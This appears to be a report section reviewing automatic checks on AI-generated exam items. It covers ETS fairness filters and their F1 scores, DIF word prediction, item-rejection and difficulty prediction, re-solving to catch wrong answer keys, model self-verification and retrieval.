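A program can read thousands of drafts while a reviewer reads a few, so even a mediocre automatic check could help if it removed the worst drafts before people saw them. Stowe and colleagues built their fairness filters for this purpose. Unfairness is harder to check automatically than a wrong answer key, because a program can test a key by solving the question, but to judge fairness it needs guidelines, reviewers' past decisions or test takers' past answers.

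### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose that 10 of 100 questions are faulty. A filter flags 12 questions, and 6 of those are faulty. Its precision, the share of flagged questions that are faulty, is 6/12, or 50%. Its recall, the share of faulty questions that it flags, is 6/10, or 60%. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Here F1 is 0.55. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. A filter that flagged all 100 questions would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 10%. Their ordinary average would be 0.55, but F1 would be 0.18.

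F1 depends partly on how common the faults are. If half of the questions were faulty, flagging every question would score 0.67, so an F1 of 0.6 would be poor. The same score would be impressive if faults were rare.

### The ETS fairness filters

From the 601 rejected passages, Stowe and colleagues set aside 48 for tuning their filters and another 48 for the final test. Half of the passages in each set were unfair. They also held back all 66 passages of two item types, conversations and replies to written requests, to test the filters on unfamiliar material. Fifteen of these were unfair. That left 439 passages for training, only 55 of them unfair.

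The team trained several small language models to classify passages as fair or unfair. DeBERTa, which classifies text rather than writing it, did best on the tuning set. The team also built a topic filter that groups passages by meaning. Staff mark each group as acceptable or not, and a new passage gets the label of the nearest group. The other filters prompted GPT-4 to answer "True" or "False".

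Scores on the tuning set varied widely with the prompt. The generic bias prompt scored zero, although it asked for passages free of special skills, culture and negative emotion. A short summary of ETS's guidelines scored 0.36, while a summary five times as long scored 0.08. A list of topics that ETS's experts had objected to scored 0.70. Adding three fair and three unfair passages, each with a brief explanation, raised the generic prompt's score to 0.61. Examples of what ETS considers fair or unfair seem to have helped GPT-4 more than a statement of the principle.

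In another method, GPT-4 revised its own prompt as it judged whether training passages were fair. It changed the prompt only after a wrong verdict. If it had missed an unfair passage, the program instructed it to make the prompt stricter, and if it had flagged a fair one, to make it more lenient. GPT-4 usually made a prompt stricter by adding a rule and more lenient by hedging an existing one. After a few corrections, the generic prompt included a warning about questions that assume a stage of life, such as retirement planning. Too many corrections made the prompts unwieldy and self-contradictory, so the team recommends using only 6 to 20 training passages.

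The table shows results on the two final test sets. The counts follow from the precision and recall in the paper's appendix.

| Filter | Familiar types: caught (of 24) | False alarms (of 24) | F1 | New types: caught (of 15) | False alarms (of 51) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 10 | 0 | 0.58 | 2 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Topic filter | 7 | 4 | 0.40 | 4 | 3 | 0.36 |
| Short guidelines prompt | 5 | 3 | 0.31 | 4 | 4 | 0.35 |
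| List of topics to avoid | 13 | 5 | 0.62 | 7 | 8 | 0.47 |
| List with examples | 16 | 4 | 0.73 | 5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| List with rewriting | 9 | 2 | 0.51 | 5 | 4 | 0.42 |
| List with examples and rewriting | 17 | 3 | 0.77 | 2 | 1 | 0.22 |
| Flagging everything | 24 | 24 | 0.67 | 15 | 51 | 0.37 |

On familiar types, the best filter scored 0.77 according to the appendix, 0.773 according to the introduction and 0.79 according to the abstract. The discrepancy is minor, since one fewer false alarm would raise 0.773 to 0.79. The small sample is a bigger problem, because the filter caught 17 of 24 cases and its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 51% to 85%.

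The rewriting contributed little. Adding it to the examples caught one more unfair passage and avoided one false alarm, but using it without the examples reduced the number of unfair passages caught from 13 to 9.

The filter that did best on familiar types caught only 2 of the 15 unfair passages of new types, and no filter caught more than 7. The paper's introduction reports a best F1 score of 0.46 on new types, for the generic prompt after rewriting. The appendix gives that prompt 0.42 and lists the highest score as 0.50, for the topic list with examples. Unfair passages were rarer in this set, which by itself lowers F1, but a filter that worked as well as it did on familiar types would still have scored about 0.66.

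The paper reports DeBERTa's results inconsistently. In the text, DeBERTa found 75% of the passages that call for irrelevant knowledge, but in the table it found 8% of those passages and 75% of the upsetting ones. The table is almost certainly right, because the same paragraph of the text describes the knowledge problems as especially difficult, and most of the other trained models show the same pattern. Words such as "disease" and "accident" help identify an upsetting passage, but nothing in the words "The Eras Tour" shows that many test takers won't recognise them. No filter caught more than 47% of the knowledge problems.

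Probably fewer than half of real drafts are unfair. If 100 of 1,000 drafts were unfair, then at the rates in the table the best filter would catch about 71 of them and flag about 113 fair ones, so only 39% of its flags would be correct. The share of unfair drafts among those that passed would fall from 10% to 3.6%. The filter could be worth using if drafts cost almost nothing to produce, but only for item types that resemble the filter's examples.

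### Predicting DIF, rejection and difficulty

ETS's filters learned from experts' opinions, but a program can also learn from test takers' answers. In *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, Hotaka Maeda of Smarter Balanced, which provides tests to American states, and Yikai Lu trained DeBERTa to predict differential item functioning (DIF) from an item's wording. They used 42,180 English and mathematics items that students in 20 states and territories answered between 2013 and 2023.

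Maeda and Lu compared eight pairs of groups. The predictions explained 32% of the variation in DIF between girls and boys but only 4% of that between Native American and White students, the pair with the fewest items. They explained 8% for English learners, although DIF varied more for this group than for any other. The program was not given the reading passages that accompanied 37% of the items, so it may have missed some causes of DIF.

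They then estimated how much each word contributed to a prediction. "Summarize" pointed to an advantage for girls, probably because the word appears in writing tasks, on which girls tend to do better than boys with the same total score. Writing is part of what the test is supposed to measure. Maeda and Lu think most words they found reflect such intended content, which could explain why reviewers often can't find anything wrong with items with DIF.

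The names "John", "Karen" and "Aaron" were associated with an advantage for White students. These names are harder to defend as intended content, but the method finds only correlations, so it cannot show that they caused the gap. Flagged words such as "a" and "two" look like noise. Word scores from two training runs that differed only in their random starting point had a correlation of 0.60, so the list of flagged words depends partly on chance. A flagged word is a good reason to reread an item, but it does not prove that the item is biased.

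Maeda and Lu (2026), in *Automated item evaluation*, tried to predict a broader outcome, whether a testing programme would permanently reject an item. Of the 52,759 items in their data, 34% had been rejected. A very small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote a two-sentence critique of each item, and trained classifiers used both the critique and the item's text to make the prediction.

When the researchers simply asked Qwen to accept or reject each item, F1 was 0.23, whereas flagging every item would have scored about 0.51. A classifier that used only the item's text reached 0.59, and adding the critiques raised its score to 0.64. The program did much better in mathematics (0.73) than in English (0.51).

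The program caught 66% of the items rejected for poor statistics but only 27% of those rejected for bias, sensitivity or accessibility. These figures cover few items, because only 19% of the rejected items in the test data had a usable reason on record. A larger critic might do better. The input also left out the answer keys, so the program could not directly detect a wrong one.

Maeda and Lu suggest a stricter setting for generated items, which are easy to replace. At that setting, the program rejects 90% of the items that deserve rejection, but also 58% of the good ones. If 34% of 1,000 items deserved rejection, about 311 items would remain after screening, and 11% of those would be bad.

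A check can also fail because the model doing it is too capable. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) asked models to label reading and writing questions from a college admission test as easy, medium or hard. GPT-5.4 labelled 57% of the hard questions easy and fewer than 5% hard. The older GPT-4.1, with output randomness set to the minimum, correctly labelled 43% of the hard questions.

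On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-5.4 scored 0.20, GPT-4.1 scored 0.58 at its best, and a small trained classifier scored 0.63. GPT-5 scored 0.41 with minimal reasoning but only 0.22 with the most. In a separate experiment, telling GPT-5 to act as a weak student raised its score from 0.14 to 0.43, though this instruction made most models worse at labeling easy questions.

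Wang and colleagues suggest that the stronger models underestimate how much trouble students have with the questions because the models can answer them easily, a problem known as the "curse of knowledge". The same weakness might make a strong model bad at noticing that a question depends on knowing about the Eras Tour. The experiment did not test this, but both tasks require estimating what other people don't know.

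### Solving the question again

Wrong answer keys are easier to look for. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of how well language models reason about statistics, compared the official keys of several exams with the answers of a group of models. If at most one model agreed with a key, the researchers checked the question by hand. They found two wrong keys among the 25 multiple-choice questions of a high-school exam and none among 48 questions from two other exams. One of the wrong keys gave the names of three sampling methods in the wrong order.

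The other questions on which models rarely matched the key were difficult, depended on an image, or referred to another question that the models hadn't seen. A person can usually identify these false alarms quickly. However, the method misses a wrong key if two or more of the models make the same mistake as the key's writer.

Other systems have the checker judge a question together with its proposed answer. In *ActuBench*, Schmidt (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 use notes on Wikipedia articles to write questions for actuaries, who calculate insurance risks. OpenAI's o3 then checked for factual errors, ambiguity and missing assumptions. If o3 found a problem, Claude had one attempt to fix it. Claude wrote the distractors only after this step, and o3 checked those too.

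Roughly three in five first drafts failed o3's check, as did just under half of the sets of distractors. About three-quarters of the failed drafts passed after one repair, which left around 15% of all items with an unresolved objection. No human experts judged the items, so these figures measure how often o3 objected rather than how often the items contained errors.

Schmidt had 50 models answer the 100 items on which they did worst, out of a pool of 200. Four models, including o3, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 mini, each matched 98 of the 100 keys. Of these three, only o3 had already checked the keys. This evidence is indirect, but probably few of the finished keys were wrong, unless these models share the same mistakes. On the hardest item, however, only 7.8% of models matched the key, far below the 25% that guessing would produce, so a person should check a key like that.

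The largest improvement on record, and the least convincing, comes from *Hallucination-Free Automatic Question & Answer Generation for Intuitive Learning* (Wang and Katsaggelos, 2026), which used GPT-4.1 nano, a small and cheap model, both to write science and mathematics questions and to check them. The checker looked for explanations that contradict the answer, questions without exactly one correct option, false facts and miscalculations. Errors fell by half after one round of revision and by more than 90% after seven.

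The paper doesn't give the number of questions or indicate that people counted the errors. If the checker counted them, the result was nearly guaranteed, because the program keeps revising a question until the checker finds no more problems or revision stops helping. Wang also works for a company that sells a learning app.

The choice of judge can change such results greatly. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used three models to judge the same answers before and after an automatic repair. The share of answers judged to contain false content fell by 28 percentage points with Qwen as the judge, 21 with Llama, and 1.5 with Gemma. A before-and-after figure from a single model is therefore weak evidence unless people have checked a sample of that model's verdicts.

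The timing of checks may also matter. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) tracked 346 false statements through a series of steps, all run by Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without checks, 61% of the statements survived to the end. A single check after the last step lowered this to 58%, and a check after every step lowered it to 16%.

The comparison gives early checks an advantage, because the final check could report errors but not correct them. The checks also compared numbers by fixed rules, which is more reliable than relying on a model's judgement. Still, the result supports Schmidt's decision to check the key before writing the distractors. If the key is wrong, one of the distractors may well be the right answer, and correcting the key afterwards means rewriting the options.

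### When the checker shares the writer's mistakes

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 questions have wrong answer keys, and that a second model solves 95% of all the questions correctly. If its mistakes are independent of the writer's, it will disagree with about 48 of the wrong keys and about 48 of the correct ones. If it instead repeats 30 of the writer's 50 mistakes and makes 20 on questions with correct keys, its accuracy is still 95%, but it catches only 20 wrong keys. A checker's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its value unless we also know how much its mistakes overlap with the writer's.

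Some evidence suggests that the overlap is large when a model checks its own work. In the Polish project, GPT-4o approved its own impossible question about multiples of 4. In Schmidt's early experiments, models flagged far fewer items in their own drafts than o3 flagged in Claude's, but that may be because o3 is stricter than the other models. Having o3 write the items and Claude check them would help separate the two explanations.

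A model's check of its own work is much more reliable when it reports an error than when it reports none. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) tested ten AI agents on tasks carried out by typing commands into a computer. When an agent's check reported an error, the work was wrong 93% of the time, but when it reported none, the work was correct only 52% of the time. These percentages depend on how often the agents' work was wrong, so they would be different for quiz questions. But a teacher who asks a chatbot to check its own quiz should give more weight to the errors it reports than to a report that there are none.

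Using a different company's model should reduce the overlap but probably won't remove it. Developers train their models on much of the same text, and the finding that different models write similar distractors suggests they may also share misconceptions.

It might also help to have the reviewing model answer a question before reading the proposed solution. *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* (2026) includes a test of this approach. Its general conclusion is that having one model review another's answers seldom works better than giving the task to the stronger model. A test maker should therefore have the strongest available model write the questions. A second model can still help by revealing disagreements for a person to resolve.

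Recent models are still unreliable judges of difficult work. In *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026), Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna graded solutions to a mathematics challenge as correct, partly correct or seriously flawed. For solutions written as computer code, they agreed with human graders 54% of the time. A structured checking procedure raised this to 63% and cut the share of overly generous verdicts from 37.5% to 26%. For proofs written in ordinary language, the procedure did not improve agreement. Most exam questions are much easier to check than these proofs, but models may also misjudge questions for advanced courses.

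### Giving the model a source

A model can also check its facts against a textbook or guideline. In retrieval, a program searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. The clearest error rates come from medical chatbots that answer questions rather than write them.

*Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots* found false content in 39% of answers about cancer without retrieval, 18% with Google search results and 2% with a curated source, so the quality of the documents mattered a lot. *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering* tested GPT-4o-mini on 85 questions about German medical guidelines. Retrieval cut wrong answers from 33% to 15% and raised fully correct answers from 20% to 58%, but 42% were still wrong or inaccurate.

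Retrieval helps less when the search finds no relevant evidence. In *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models*, the search found relevant evidence for only 48 of 104 questions. Retrieval raised the average accuracy of 25 models from 68% to 81% on those 48 questions, and from 67% to 75% on all 104.

A model can still write flawed questions when it is given source material. In *Enhancing Student Learning with LLM-Generated Retrieval Practice Questions* (2025), instructors put their data science course material in the prompt and typically had to generate at least 15 multiple-choice questions to get five good ones. One programming question had no correct option, although the correct answer followed from the material. Other questions used concepts that the course had never covered. Students learned more with the selected questions than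 without any practice, so selecting them may have been worth the effort.

Retrieval and re-solving complement each other in finding wrong answer keys. Retrieval is better suited to checking a date or a drug dose, which a model may recall incorrectly, while re-solving is better suited to a calculation, whose exact answer is rarely in a textbook.

### Reducing bias at the source

A developer can try to prevent unfair items instead of catching them afterward. ETS changed its writing prompts, but Stowe and colleagues do not report whether the changes lowered the share of unfair passages. ETS could next add the list of topics to avoid to those prompts, though this would narrow the content.

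The effect of generating extra passages and discarding the flagged ones is easier to measure. If 10% of drafts are unfair, discarding everything that ETS's best filter flags would remove about 18% of the drafts and reduce the unfair share of the rest to 3.6%. DeBERTa, which raised no false alarms on familiar types, would remove only about 4% of the drafts, but around 6% of the remaining passages would be unfair. Both filters would mostly remove upsetting passages and leave many that depend on special knowledge.

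Training a model to avoid words associated with DIF could do more harm than good. A model that learned to avoid "summarize" would narrow the gap between girls and boys by writing fewer questions about writing, so the test would measure less of what it should.

For marks and feedback, the simplest change is to leave personal details such as the student's name, income and race out of the prompt. The model then cannot respond to them directly, but it also loses information that may be relevant, like a disability that calls for a different format. It can still respond to the student's writing style, and the essay-marking experiment showed that telling a model to ignore style is not enough.

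A developer could test a change of prompt or training by having experts blindly review items generated with and without it. The experts should also check the answer keys and the range of topics, because a change that makes items fairer could make them less accurate or less varied.
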